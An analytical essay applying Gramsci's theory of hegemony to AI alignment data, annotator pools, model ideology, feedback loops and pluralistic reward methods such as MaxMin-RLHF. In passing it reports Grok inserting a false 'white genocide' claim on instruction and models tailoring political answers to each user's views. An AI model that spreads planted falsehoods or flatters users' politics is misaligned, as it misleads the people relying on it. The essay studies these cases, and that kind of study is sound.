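The researchers recruited mainly by country, sex, age and ethnicity, whereas Gramsci defines groups by their place in the economy. PRISM includes employment and education, though, and D3CODE asked people to rate their own social standing. A finding about men and women, or about Brazil and France, is relevant to his theory only if one of the two groups leads the other.

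### A wider pool

Invented figures can illustrate the first prediction. Suppose 85 per cent of managers prefer the quiet word, but only 30 per cent of workers would if they judged by what they stand to gain. Replacing half of an all-manager pool with workers who judge this way would cut support from 85 to 57.5 per cent. If the workers have instead adopted the managers' outlook and 75 per cent of them prefer the quiet word, support would fall only to 80 per cent.

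Someone who favours the sampling bias explanation can account for that result too, by saying that workers and managers don't differ much after all. The small change is evidence for hegemony only if we have independent grounds for the 30 per cent, and these are hard to find. We might look at who gains money from each answer, or at how workers in similar jobs voted on a union. An observer who simply declares what workers' interests are faces the problem of false consciousness again.

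PRISM shows that the make-up of an annotator pool matters. Kirk and colleagues simulated a small group choosing one model for everybody and checked how much the rest of the population liked the choice. In the American sample, groups of 100 men tended to choose models that the population liked less than those chosen by representative groups of the same size. Groups of 100 white people chose at least as well as representative groups for the population as a whole, but worse for people who were not white. No model suited everyone, and the most popular one had a 45 per cent chance of being someone's favourite when it appeared with three others, compared with 25 per cent by chance.

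These results are evidence against the idea that everybody wants the same thing from a chatbot. They are weaker evidence about outlooks, because the models differed in style as well as substance. Participants marked down answers that refused to engage, for instance, and tended to prefer longer ones. Some of the gaps between groups may also be due to chance. One model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than overall, but Kirk and colleagues found that even random groups of 100 produced quite different rankings of the leading models.

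Before building Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues ran a survey that dealt with values more directly. The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, totaling 15,000 people. For each of 20 everyday prompts, participants chose among four answers. The researchers had selected three of these to differ in values, with one at each extreme and one in between. The fourth was a language model's ordinary reply. Most of the prompts concerned two contrasts that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel found in surveys around the world, one between secular and rational values and traditional ones, and the other between self-expression and economic and physical security.

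In all five countries, people's average scores clustered around the middle, but a substantial share fell towards each extreme. The 21 language models Zhang and colleagues tested were far more alike. In English, almost all their scores fell on the side of secularism and self-expression, a range that covered only 41 per cent of people's scores. Representative samples of people who had a real choice therefore showed no single dominant outlook, at least on these values.

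But the spread among people may be smaller than it looks. If the two contrasts shared their prompts equally, each participant made only about seven choices on each. People choosing at random among the three selected answers would also average near the middle, but with so few choices, about a quarter of them would score below 0.3 or above 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Zhang and colleagues' main analysis also left out cases where someone preferred the model's ordinary reply, which is where acceptance of the usual outlook would have shown.

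Their next experiment matters more for the first prediction. They had an AI judge pick the answer to each PRISM prompt that best fitted a chosen value, such as respect for tradition, and then trained models on the judge's choices. When the judge chose among answers from ordinary sampling, the fine-tuned models did little better than chance at expressing the chosen value, even though the judge had favoured it throughout. When the judge chose among four answers that one model had been told to write to represent diverse values, the fine-tuned models beat the originals about 70 to 90 per cent of the time.

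As in Bhatia and colleagues' experiments, the judge's outlook had little effect unless the answers differed in outlook. With ordinary sampling, only 15 per cent of sets of four answers included any that leaned traditional. A developer could recruit a thousand trade unionists and see no change in the data if all the answers recommend raising the matter privately. Recruiting a wider range of annotators may therefore change little even if their beliefs differ, so a test of the first prediction has to vary the answers as well as the annotators.

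### Questions nobody argues about

Gramsci's theory predicts that people will largely agree on issues where their interests conflict but hardly anyone argues in public. For example, workers and employers plainly have different interests in who pays for an hour of overtime. If nobody is campaigning about it, Gramsci would expect the two groups to give much the same advice, whereas a theory that people simply follow their interests would predict that they differ. This is a riskier prediction than that people disagree more about contested issues, which is almost true by definition and so would not support Gramsci if confirmed.

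PRISM asked participants for two conversations about anything they liked, two about something important to them, and two about something controversial in their own community. Some models did well in one kind of conversation and badly in another. Kirk and colleagues also found groups of people who had asked nearly the same question. In one group, seven religious and seven irreligious participants had all asked, in effect, whether God exists. People's preferences still differed across such groups. This fits the second prediction, but almost any theory would predict the same result, because people know they disagree about religion.

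In the Indian study, by contrast, people in the five regions gave the same answer to fewer than four in ten questions about everyday customs. People take these customs for granted about as much as they do any belief, so taking something for granted is clearly not enough to make it common to everyone. A Gramscian could reply that nobody rules India through its household customs, so no dominant group had a reason to spread one version. This reply is reasonable, but it limits the prediction to beliefs that help somebody to lead.

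DICES has a better design for this purpose, since the same 104 people judged every conversation. About 22 per cent of the conversations dealt with race and 14 per cent with politics, while more than 40 per cent were harmless, mostly banter. One could measure how far Black and white raters agreed with each other on each topic. Aroyo and colleagues describe agreement within groups, and which group agreed most depends on the measure. Latino raters agreed most on a measure of reliability, but white raters had the largest share choosing the most popular answer. Neither measure tests the prediction, because raters can agree within their own group and still disagree with another group.

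Following a single issue over time would be more informative. Suppose annotators from both groups judge the overtime answers every month, and in March the unions begin a national campaign against unpaid hours. If workers had accepted the quiet word because nobody questioned it, their ratings should move away from the managers' after March. Sampling bias would not predict this change, because the pool stays the same. The campaign might have persuaded workers of something false, but the change would still show that their earlier agreement depended on nobody questioning the quiet word.

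### Principles and choices

PRISM comes closest to testing the third prediction. In the survey, participants rated how important it was in general that a chatbot be factual, well written, in line with their values and so on. After each conversation, they rated the same qualities as reasons for their choice in that conversation. Kirk and colleagues found only weak correlations between the two sets of ratings.

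This divergence may not be the kind Gramsci described. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the models, the conversations or the design of the task may explain it. Ratings after the conversations also clustered near the top of the scale, which lowers a correlation regardless of what people believe. A weak correlation also doesn't show that the divergence has a consistent direction. Contradictory consciousness implies that workers will endorse the managers' principle and then depart from it in a concrete case, and that managers will do this much less.

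Suppose that 80 per cent of managers and 60 per cent of workers agree that disputes at work are best settled informally. If one choice in five is a random click, and everyone otherwise follows their principle, 74 per cent of managers and 58 per cent of workers will choose the informal option. Carelessness therefore produces a larger gap between principle and choice among managers (6 points) than among workers (2 points), because the managers' majority was larger. If 78 per cent of managers but only 40 per cent of workers choose the informal option, carelessness cannot be the reason, and Gramsci's explanation is much more plausible.

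D3CODE provides most of the data needed for such a test. Participants rated 40 comments each, then answered a 36-item questionnaire about six moral values, including care, equality and deference to authority. Davani and colleagues report that perceptions of offensiveness varied substantially between regions and that individual moral values shaped them. Researchers could test the third prediction by checking whether the link between values and ratings is weaker, and leans in a particular direction, among people who place themselves low in society. However, the comments that mention social groups concern gender, sexual orientation and religion, so they might reveal something about women's position but little about workers'.

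D3CODE suggests how hard it is to learn what participants think. Participants could say that they did not understand a comment, and those in North America, Western Europe and Oceania did so about 6 per cent of the time, compared with about 2 per cent in sub-Saharan Africa and the region around China. English-language comments probably did not puzzle Americans and Australians three times as often. Davani and colleagues had accepted only people who reported a high level of English, so some participants may have been reluctant to admit difficulty to whoever was paying them. They may also have noticed fewer ambiguities.

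Community Alignment offers another approach, because annotators explained their choices in 44 per cent of comparisons. A researcher could look for workers whose choices and explanations express different outlooks, such as those who chose the union answer but justified it in a manager's terms, perhaps by saying that it would improve productivity.

### What discussion might change

A larger sample makes an estimate more precise but does not systematically raise or lower it. If 70 per cent of workers prefer the quiet word, a random sample of 100 will usually find between 61 and 79 per cent, and a sample of 10,000 between 69 and 71. The fourth prediction is that organised discussion among the workers would change the share who prefer the quiet word.

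Gramsci expected little from a single debate. He imagined an ordinary man who loses an argument to someone cleverer but keeps his opinion, trusting that others in his group could have answered better. Gramsci thought this reasonable, since the man would otherwise have to change his mind every time he met a better talker. He therefore considered the logical force of a new idea "a very long way from being decisive". He thought people's outlook changed through organisation, constant repetition, and leaders who came from the group and stayed in contact with it, so an hour's online discussion between strangers would be a poor test of his theory.

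In PRISM, Community Alignment, DICES and D3CODE, people judged alone. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that group deliberation may produce different results from asking people individually, and there is good evidence for this outside AI. In the late 1990s, eight electricity companies in Texas brought random samples of their customers together for a weekend to discuss energy policy, using a method devised by the political scientist James Fishkin. On average, the share willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52 to 84 per cent. Polling more customers without the discussions would not have revealed this change. However, the samples were cross-sections of customers, so the result does not show that subordinate groups changed their views most. Participants also read briefing papers and questioned experts, so the result does not show that discussion, rather than information, changed their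 views.

A proper test would separate these. Some workers and managers would only read a balanced account of the options. Others would read the same account and also meet weekly with people in similar jobs. If reading alone changes everybody's judgments, they had simply lacked information. The fourth prediction holds if workers who meet change their judgments much more than workers who only read, and managers show no such difference.

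A more awkward possibility is that discussion simply pushes groups further in the direction they already leaned. Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni found in 1969 that French students, who on the whole liked de Gaulle, liked him more after discussing him. But the two theories predict different results here. If 70 per cent of workers start out favouring the quiet word, the French result suggests that talking will raise that figure, while Gramsci's theory suggests that it will fall, perhaps below half.

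Even a fall would leave doubt about its cause. Gramsci thought that groups need organisers, and workers who came out in favour of the union might have adopted that view from whoever ran the meetings. Comparing groups with different organisers, and asking the workers again six months later, would show how much of the change was the workers' own.

### When people agree because the advice is good

We can explain most agreement between annotators without a theory of power. Nearly everyone will prefer an answer that tells a person with chest pain to call an ambulance, because nearly everyone wants to live and the advice is right. Telling a worker to have a quiet word with their manager about unpaid hours may be good advice too. It takes little effort and leaves other options open, and the manager may not know about the hours.

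Gramsci would not have denied this. His idea of good sense implies that some widely held beliefs are sound, and he also thought that arbitrary ideologies fade fairly quickly because people stop accepting ideas that don't meet their needs. But someone who treats every agreement as borrowed and every disagreement as a sign of good sense is using the theory carelessly, because no evidence could prove them wrong.

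One way to distinguish shared interests from borrowed consent is to reverse who benefits. In the reversed case, a payroll error has given an employee an hour's extra pay every day, and the question is whether the firm should have a quiet word with her or start formal proceedings to recover the money. If 80 per cent of workers recommend the quiet word both here and in the overtime case, they probably like to settle things informally, which could serve anyone. If 80 per cent recommend it when the firm owes the money but only 40 per cent when the employee does, they are asking for patience mainly from the weaker side. The two cases differ in that a manager's quiet word has authority behind it and an employee's does not, but a gap that large would still be hard to explain as a preference for informality.

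Whether the advice is correct is partly a question of fact. Researchers could follow employees who tried each approach and find out who was paid, how soon, and who lost their job. If raising the problem quietly usually works, annotators who prefer it may simply be right. If it works better only because firms punish people who go to a union, the annotators have still judged the situation accurately, but they have recognised coercion, and their agreement is weak evidence about whether they accept the employer's view.

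Trade union representatives would make a useful comparison group. They know both routes well, have seen how such disputes end, and have less reason than most employees to see things as managers do. If they too recommend a quiet word as the first step, a Gramscian should accept that annotators who chose it were probably showing good sense.

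## Whose worldview it is and which institutions spread it

An outlook is hegemonic only if it serves a dominant group and identifiable institutions spread it. Critics who apply the word to AI models disagree about which group that is. Kronlund-Drouault thinks the models carry the ideology of the ruling class, because nearly all the firms that train them pursue profit and have class interests to protect. Zuckerman blames people much like himself, whose blogs and articles supplied the training text. These accounts are hard to combine, because the owner of an AI company and a left-leaning blogger have different interests.

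### Four candidates for the leading group

Owners of AI companies have the most obvious power, because they hire the staff, pay for the data and can stop a release. If they are the leading group in Gramsci's sense, we should expect models to defend what their position depends on, such as private property, profits and the right to manage a workforce. In Gramsci's account, a leading group can make concessions on almost everything else, so a model's support for same-sex marriage isn't evidence for or against the owners' leadership.

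Chalkidis concludes that development teams, acting for their employers, most likely chose the objectives in all six model families he examined, although he found no explicit statement of this for half of them. The objectives go back to a 2021 paper by Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic, who proposed that a model should be helpful, honest and harmless. They chose these criteria partly because the wording was "simple and memorable". In Gramsci's terms, engineers are a dominant group's deputies, so technical staff would be a leading group in their own right only if they got their way against their employers' wishes.

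Educated Western professionals wrote much of the training text. Zuckerman describes the people who put most of this text online as WEIRD, psychologists' acronym for societies that are Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. If these writers are the leading group in Gramsci's sense, models from rival companies should share an outlook, because the companies draw on much the same text. The models should also have that outlook before a company hires any annotators.

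States can regulate models and influence what their citizens publish. The Chinese government requires Chinese models to embed socialist values, as Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*. If states are the main institutions spreading the worldview, models should differ by country, most of all on subjects that governments care about.

### The outlook in the answers

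Haslett and colleagues gave two questionnaires to ten Chinese and ten American models and compared the answers with those of several thousand people in the two countries. One questionnaire covers moral concerns such as loyalty and purity. The other, from the World Values Survey, asks whether acts such as divorce and euthanasia can be justified. On both, the models as a group answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the World Values Survey questions, the models' similarity to Americans exceeded their similarity to Chinese people by an average of 0.30, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. This gap was only 0.03 smaller for the Chinese models. Asking in Chinese, or telling a model that it was Chinese, made its answers only slightly more like those of Chinese people.

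The psychologist Mohammad Atari compared an earlier model's answers with national averages for 94,278 people in 65 countries, according to IT Brief Australia. Zuckerman cites his conclusion that such models lean towards WEIRD values. IT Brief New Zealand reports that the results hardly changed when Atari's team tried newer models and translated the questions into Spanish.

The lean may have grown as OpenAI refined its early models. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Countries Celebrate Thanksgiving*, asked three of these models in various languages to list ten public holidays, ten songs, ten books and so on. In languages other than English, an average of 3.1 items in ten from text-davinci-003 suited the culture of the language, compared with 1.4 from ChatGPT and 1.2 from GPT-4. Wang and colleagues suspect that safety training, most of which was in English, caused the drop.

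All this suggests that the worldview belongs more to the writers of the text than to states, but *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* seems to point the other way. In it, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages, then had each model rate how favourable its own description was. Chinese models answering in Chinese described Chinese, Russian and North Korean leaders more favourably, while American models answering in English described Hong Kong's opposition politicians more favourably. *AI Bias*, a working paper on four American and Chinese models, also reports meaningful differences in their answers to the World Values Survey.

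These findings are compatible. Buyl and colleagues compared models with one another, while Haslett and colleagues compared them with people, and two models can differ from each other while both are closer to Americans. The studies also covered different topics, and a government cares more about how a chatbot describes its leaders than about how it answers questions on divorce. States can also influence models without giving developers orders. Hannah Waight and colleagues put political questions to GPT-3.5 and other models in English and 37 other languages. According to *The Economist*, as quoted in Why Evolution Is True's *More biases of AI models* (2026), the less free a country's media were, the more the answers in its language favoured the regime.

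"The creators" may also be too broad a term. Buyl and colleagues found Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok at opposite ends of the range of American models, with Gemini more favourable to progressive figures, but did not try to identify the causes. In *The Shibboleth Effect*, Mehmetcik (2026) had six models simulate a maritime crisis in English and in Turkish. Meta's Llama 4 made more threats in Turkish and Gemini made far fewer, although both are American. The results do not support the idea of a single Western outlook that appears whenever the language changes, though he ran only ten games in each language and each model always played the same country.

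Questions about religion and divorce can't show whether owners lead, because owners have little at stake in them. A better question is whether people who become very rich usually deserve their success, which *The Economist* asked 25 models in 2026. Grok mostly agreed, ChatGPT partly agreed, Claude partly disagreed and DeepSeek disagreed. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) offered eight models 119 positions on human nature, society and reality. The models agreed on about half of them, including that the social and political order is unjust. Only DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen endorsed collectivism.

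This is a problem for the view that owners lead, because Gramsci expected a ruling outlook to make the existing order seem natural. A defender of that view might reply that a company's chatbot can condemn injustice in general without harming the company, provided it still advises users to raise complaints privately with their manager. That reply is reasonable, but it needs evidence that models give such cautious advice when a user asks about a particular firm.

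The owners' interests may be easier to see in the kind of help models give than in their politics. *Values in the Wild* (2025) found that more than half of the values Claude expressed in real conversations were practical or epistemic, such as accessibility and historical accuracy. Chalkidis also cites research that found preference datasets mostly reward providing information and give less weight to civic values and well-being. A company that sells a service would want this emphasis, but most of its customers would want it too.

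On social and moral questions, then, the people who wrote the text are the best candidates, but the text alone doesn't explain everything. Lopez-Sola and colleagues found that a Llama model that had only been pre-trained rated the world about as good and safe as people do, while the version Meta trained further rated it clearly worse. For this training Meta used example answers, a reward model and DPO, so it is unclear how much the annotators contributed.

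### Grok as a hard case

Elon Musk, who owns xAI, has publicly objected when Grok's answers contradicted his views. Zuckerman recalls that Grok once listed misinformation as humanity's most pressing problem in response to users' questions. After Musk complained, its answer changed to low fertility rates. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up a supposed white genocide in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, and its replies cited instructions to accept the genocide as real. Zuckerman sees such crude methods as a sign of weakness, because an owner who controlled a model's outlook would not need to dictate individual answers.

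Grok's behaviour has since changed. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 conversations with six systems in which scripted users revealed their politics in passing before asking a question. Grok 3 had accommodated both liberals and conservatives on abortion, but Grok 4.3 accommodated only conservatives and gave liberals centrist answers. Timoneda points out that outsiders usually can't tell whether such behaviour comes from training, hidden instructions or a filter. xAI may therefore have learned to train an outlook into the model, or it may only have become better at writing instructions. *Don't Change My View* (2025) reproduces the published instructions for Grok 4, which asked for a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint" on political questions.

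Other measurements don't show Grok moving steadily in the direction its owner wants. *The Economist* found Grok models more centrist than other models on economics but just as liberal on social issues. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) calls the evidence mixed, since some evaluations put Grok among the left-leaning majority and another found it the only right-leaning model of eight. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) scored how consistently models treat matching requests from opposite political sides. Grok's average rose from 54 per cent for Grok 3 to 68 for Grok 4.1 Fast, then fell to 48 for Grok 4.3. Some of the disagreement may come from the tests. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) warns that how researchers construct prompts can affect the political stance they measure.

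Musk has also tried to found a rival institution, a strategy Gramsci would have recognised. xAI's model writes Grokipedia, an encyclopedia meant as a less biased alternative to Wikipedia. In *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, Koch and Posztos (2026) used a text classifier to estimate how conservative the author of each politician's biography seemed. Grokipedia's version seemed more conservative than Wikipedia's for 89 per cent of Republicans and 53 per cent of Democrats. But its biographies of the most liberal politicians seemed further left than Wikipedia's, and the biographies of Republicans whose races Musk's political action committee had funded shifted no further right than those of comparable Republicans. Koch and Posztos suggest that the model may write about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters. The classifier can't distinguish endorsing a politician's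 views from describing them, so part of the effect may only reflect fuller descriptions of those views.

I don't think Musk's frustration with Grok could refute the idea of class hegemony, because he is a single owner and Gramsci was writing about classes. Musk's complaints have also mostly concerned misinformation, race and his own reputation, and other owners seem content with models that are liberal on such matters. His frustration does count against the simpler view that whoever owns a model decides its opinions.

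No answer from a model could count against Gramsci's theory if the professionals who wrote the text were treated as deputies of the owning class, as a Gramscian could argue they are. Agreement with owners would be taken as evidence of the owners' leadership, and so would disagreement, because it would be attributed to their deputies. A fairer test would use questions on which professionals and owners want different things and owners have a lot to lose, such as whether AI companies should pay for the text they train on. If models consistently favored the writers and the companies did not train them to answer differently, it would be hard to argue that owners lead.

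### Leadership without a class

The leading group is hard to identify, which fits the account of hegemony that Ernesto Laclau and the Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe gave in *Hegemony and Socialist Strategy* (1985). They praised Gramsci for seeing that a leading group has to build an alliance, but objected that he still expected one of the main economic classes to be at the alliance's centre. In their version, any group can lead by getting one of its own demands to stand for many other people's, and the alliance changes what its members think they want.

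Poland in 1980 shows how this works. Workers at the Gdańsk shipyard went on strike to get a dismissed crane operator, Anna Walentynowicz, her job back. Within weeks their movement, Solidarity, had come to stand for the grievances of Catholics, intellectuals and farmers. These groups wanted quite different things but had the same opponent, and the movement's name held them together partly because it was vague.

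"Harmless" could work the same way for AI, as *The Empty Signifier Problem* argues "alignment" does. Parents worried about their children, civil rights groups worried about slurs, governments worried about weapons and company lawyers worried about lawsuits can all demand a harmless model. On Laclau and Mouffe's account, the group whose meaning everyone adopts is leading the others, for instance when it settles whether advice to join a union is harmless. That group might be a handful of researchers who wanted criteria that were easy to remember.

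This fits the evidence better than a class theory does, but perhaps only because it rules out so little. If any group can lead and any alliance can support it, a critic can find somebody who shares a model's outlook, whatever it is, and call them hegemonic. The Marxist theorist Norman Geras attacked the book in 1987 on roughly these grounds, arguing that it left no way to explain why one group wins and another loses. Laclau and Mouffe replied, correctly, that denying classes a guaranteed role does not make every outcome equally likely, but they gave few rules for predicting outcomes.

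A researcher could make the theory easier to refute by committing to a prediction in advance. Suppose a company, a union and a church each write a definition of "harmless", and annotators work under one of the three for a month. Afterwards they rate new answers anonymously, using whatever definition they like. If those who worked under the union's or the church's definition drift back to the company's, the company's meaning is the one they take for granted. If the annotators each return to a different personal standard, none of the three institutions has made its definition the accepted one.

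### Schools, churches and newspapers

Gramsci's schools, churches and newspapers each have a rough counterpart in AI.

Hua and Raley's comparison of annotation with schooling applies best to data vendors. Ugwuanyi (2026), in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, draws on an argument that annotators come to accept a system's standard of good English even when it devalues their own. But a vendor may have an adult for only six weeks, far less than the years a school has to form a child. Annotators might also influence the standard. Commentators have blamed Nigerian annotators for ChatGPT's frequent use of the word "delve", though Ugwuanyi found that "delve into" is most common in several Asian varieties of English and that Nigeria is not near the top.

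Benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, are more like examinations. Ugwuanyi notes that two well-known benchmarks, GLUE and SuperGLUE, tested a narrow range of American English. He also cites an evaluation of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which replies to non-standard varieties of English contained 19 per cent more stereotyping and 25 per cent more demeaning content than replies to standard American English. A developer that trains a model to do well on a benchmark may neglect whatever the benchmark doesn't test. However, benchmarks influence developers, and few members of the public have heard of them, so they can spread an outlook only through the models.

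The rules that AI companies publish for their models, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, look a little like a church's catechism. Gramsci admired the Catholic Church's determination to keep its theologians and ordinary believers in one faith. But companies write their rules mainly to train the model, and most users will never read them.

Chatbots most resemble newspapers in their reach, and Timoneda cites company figures of more than 900 million monthly users each for OpenAI and Google. But a newspaper prints the same editorial for every reader, while a chatbot's answers can vary with the user. In Timoneda's experiment, OpenAI's GPT took each user's side on abortion, Google's Gemma refused to take a position with anyone, and Claude answered strongly conservative users 35 per cent of the time and almost never answered anyone else. A chatbot that agrees with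 every user about abortion could hardly bring them to a single view of it. It might still spread habits that all its answers share, such as treating a dispute at work as a problem of communication.

### The feedback loop

Unlike a newspaper, a chatbot also learns from what its readers go on to write. Zuckerman compares the process to the ouroboros, the mythical snake that swallows its own tail. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) describes a similar cycle with four steps.

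1. People use a model, and some of them move towards its views.
2. They write text that reflects those views, sometimes with the model's help.
3. Some of them also rate outputs, as paid annotators or as ordinary users.
4. Developers train the next model on the text and the ratings.

There is good evidence that models can change opinions. In 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set up to favour one side, and they were about twice as likely as those without an assistant to argue for that side. Their answers to a later survey also shifted. In follow-up experiments with 2,582 people on issues such as the death penalty, warning participants about the bias did not remove its effect. Timoneda cites another study, in which conversations with an AI model reduced belief in conspiracy theories by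 about 20 per cent. Some models are more persuasive than others. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found Claude the most persuasive and Grok the least. Most of these experiments used models instructed to persuade, so they don't show how much ordinary use changes opinions.

Models also change how people write. In 2025, Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha had 118 Indians and Americans write about subjects such as their favourite food and festival, some of them with an AI model suggesting words. The suggestions tended towards pizza and Christmas. Indians accepted about 25 per cent of the suggestions and Americans 19 per cent, and the Indians' writing became more like the Americans'. Ugwuanyi found that "delve into" appeared 1.5 to 1.7 times per million words in online news from 2018 to 2022, and 4.7 times in 2023. Sourati and colleagues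 report that styles have also become less varied on Reddit and in scientific writing. A shared style is weaker evidence of a shared worldview than a shared opinion is, because people can pick up a phrase without changing their views.

Later models learn from text that earlier models wrote, and this can make their output less varied. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that when they trained successive versions of a small language model, each on the previous version's output, rare material disappeared and the text got worse. Keeping a tenth of the original human text in the training data greatly reduced the damage.

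No published experiment seems to have followed people from using a slanted chatbot to rating other models' answers, and then tested a model trained on those ratings. Such an experiment would not be hard to run. Half of a group of annotators could spend a month using an assistant that favours raising complaints privately, while the other half used a balanced one. Researchers could then train a separate reward model on each half's anonymous ratings.

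Until somebody does this, we have to rely on simulations. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), Tianyi Qiu and colleagues simulated the loop with language models in place of people and found that it could entrench a group's existing beliefs. In records of real conversations, they also found that the variety of ideas fell abruptly after new GPT versions were released. That fits the theory, but the drop could also have happened because the new versions attracted different users.

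Suppose the loop starts with 55 per cent of users favouring the quiet word. Developers build each new model from a neutral starting point, using a representative sample of users' preferences and β = 0.1. Suppose also that, between one model and the next, the share of users who favour the word moves a tenth of the way towards the rate at which the current model recommends it. The first model recommends the quiet word 88 per cent of the time, which raises the share of users who favour it to 58 per cent. The second recommends it 97 per cent of the time. After ten models, 84 per cent of users favour it. If 45 per cent had favoured it at the start, 16 per cent would favour it after ten models.

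The change in this example comes entirely from training that magnifies a majority, since nobody recruited a biased pool. With β = 1, each model would match its users and opinion would stay at 55 per cent. Users' experience can also limit the effect. If their working lives pull them a tenth of the way back towards 55 per cent each time, support levels off at about 78 per cent.

In this loop, a slant can also pass from one model's text to another model without persuading anybody. In 2023, Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that between 33 and 46 per cent of crowd workers used a language model for a summarising task that researchers were paying them to do themselves. AI systems had cited Grokipedia about 356,000 times by March 2026, according to figures that Koch and Posztos quote. Gramsci's theory is about people who accept an outlook, so it barely applies to this part of the process.

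## Pluralistic aggregation and where the comparison fails

In the feedback loop, a 55 per cent majority grew to 84 per cent because training magnified whichever view was ahead. Developers don't have to train models that way. Researchers have designed several methods of pluralistic aggregation, which combine judgments in ways that keep or protect disagreement instead of reducing it to one average ranking. These methods are a hard case for a Gramscian because hegemony works through an outlook that other groups come to accept, whereas a model trained by one of these methods can serve a minority well even if the minority accepts nothing of the majority's outlook.

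### Two groups and three answers

Suppose a chatbot can give three answers about unpaid overtime. Answer A is to have a quiet word with the manager. Answer B is to send the manager a written record of the hours, and to go to the union if nothing changes within a month. Answer C is to go straight to the union. (B and C stood for different answers in the earlier voting example.) Group M makes up 70 per cent of the population and group N makes up 30 per cent. Everyone values each answer on a scale from 0 to 1.

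| | A: quiet word | B: record first, then union | C: union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group M (70%) | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Group N (30%) | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |

If people always choose the answer they value more, A beats each rival by 70 to 30. It also has the highest Borda count, at 70 per cent, against 50 for B and 30 for C. Ordinary RLHF would therefore favour A, and N's members would get an answer they consider worthless.

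Other rules give other results. Maximising the average value selects B, which averages 0.8, compared with 0.7 for A and 0.3 for C. Maximising the value to the worse-off group also selects B, because that group gets 0.8 under B and nothing under A or C. Proportional sampling picks a person at random for each conversation and gives that person's favourite answer, so it produces A 70 per cent of the time and C 30 per cent. A model with access to each user's group could give M's members A and N's members C.

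| Rule | Answer | Value to M | Value to N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority or Borda | A | 1 | 0 |
| Highest average | B | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Best worst case | B | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Proportional sampling | A 70%, C 30% | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Steering by group | A for M, C for N | 1 | 1 |

Both groups would do better here if the chatbot always gave B, but proportional sampling never produces B because B is nobody's favourite. Proportional sampling may sound like the fairest way to choose one policy for everybody, and it can represent the disagreement accurately, while still serving both groups poorly.

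### Protecting the worst-off group

Developers often don't know which annotators have similar preferences. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) therefore groups annotators by their choices. The developer chooses the number of groups and starts with one reward model for each. Software assigns each annotator to the reward model that best predicts their choices, then retrains each model on the choices of the annotators assigned to it. It repeats these two steps until the groups stop changing.

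The chatbot's own training then proceeds in rounds. In each round, the software finds the group whose reward model gives the chatbot's current answers the lowest average score, and adjusts the chatbot to raise that score. If another group falls behind, training switches to that group. The method is looking for the model with the highest value of:

(lowest average reward of any group) − β × drift

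Here β and drift mean the same as in ordinary RLHF. Chakraborty and colleagues also proved that a single reward model must serve some groups badly. The minimum shortfall they derive for a group grows as its preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the annotators falls.

The test of the method used GPT-4 to simulate annotators from two groups with different written preferences. After four rounds, the software had assigned every annotator to the correct group. When the groups were equal in size, a single reward model predicted the second group's choices 70 per cent of the time. When the first group outnumbered the second by ten to one, this fell to 42 per cent, which is worse than chance. A chatbot trained on the lopsided data beat the original model in 55 per cent of comparisons by the majority's standards, but in only 45 per cent by the minority's. The MaxMin version won 57.5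 per cent by the majority's standards and 60 per cent by the minority's. The test had only 50 questions, so the majority's small gain may be due to chance, but there is no sign that protecting the minority made the chatbot much worse for the majority.

This test was easy because the annotators were simulated. GPT-4 had been told what to prefer, so the two groups differed clearly, and no annotator had a reason to hide a preference. Real annotators might be harder to sort into groups.

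The method also has to compare scores between groups, but the Bradley–Terry formula provides no way to do this because its predictions depend only on the differences between answers' scores. Adding five points to all of N's scores would leave every predicted choice unchanged but make N look better off than M and end N's protection. Someone therefore has to decide what counts as an equal score for two groups.

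### Keeping the disagreement in the reward model

A developer can also record disagreement without identifying groups. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning, in which the reward model estimates a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score. If it worked perfectly in our example, A would have an average of 0.7 and a wide spread, and B an average of 0.8 and no spread. A cautious developer could rank answers by the low end of the range, which is 0 for A and C but 0.8 for B. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot, ranking answers this way made their reward model much less likely to prefer harmful answers. However, the range shows only that people disagree about A, not who they are or what they would like instead.

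Another approach keeps several complete viewpoints. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train a small set of weighted reward models. They want the set to be "pairwise calibrated", which means that for any two answers, the total weight of the reward models that prefer one of them matches the share of annotators who do. In our example, a reward model with M's ranking would get a weight of 0.7, and one with N's ranking would get 0.3.

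To build such a set, they fit one reward model to the annotators' vote shares, fit a second to the first one's errors, adjust the weights, and repeat. On four datasets, sets of two to four reward models matched the vote shares better than any single reward model that picks a winner could. The developer can then train a chatbot on each reward model and show users all the answers, let them choose a chatbot, or pick one at random according to the weights.

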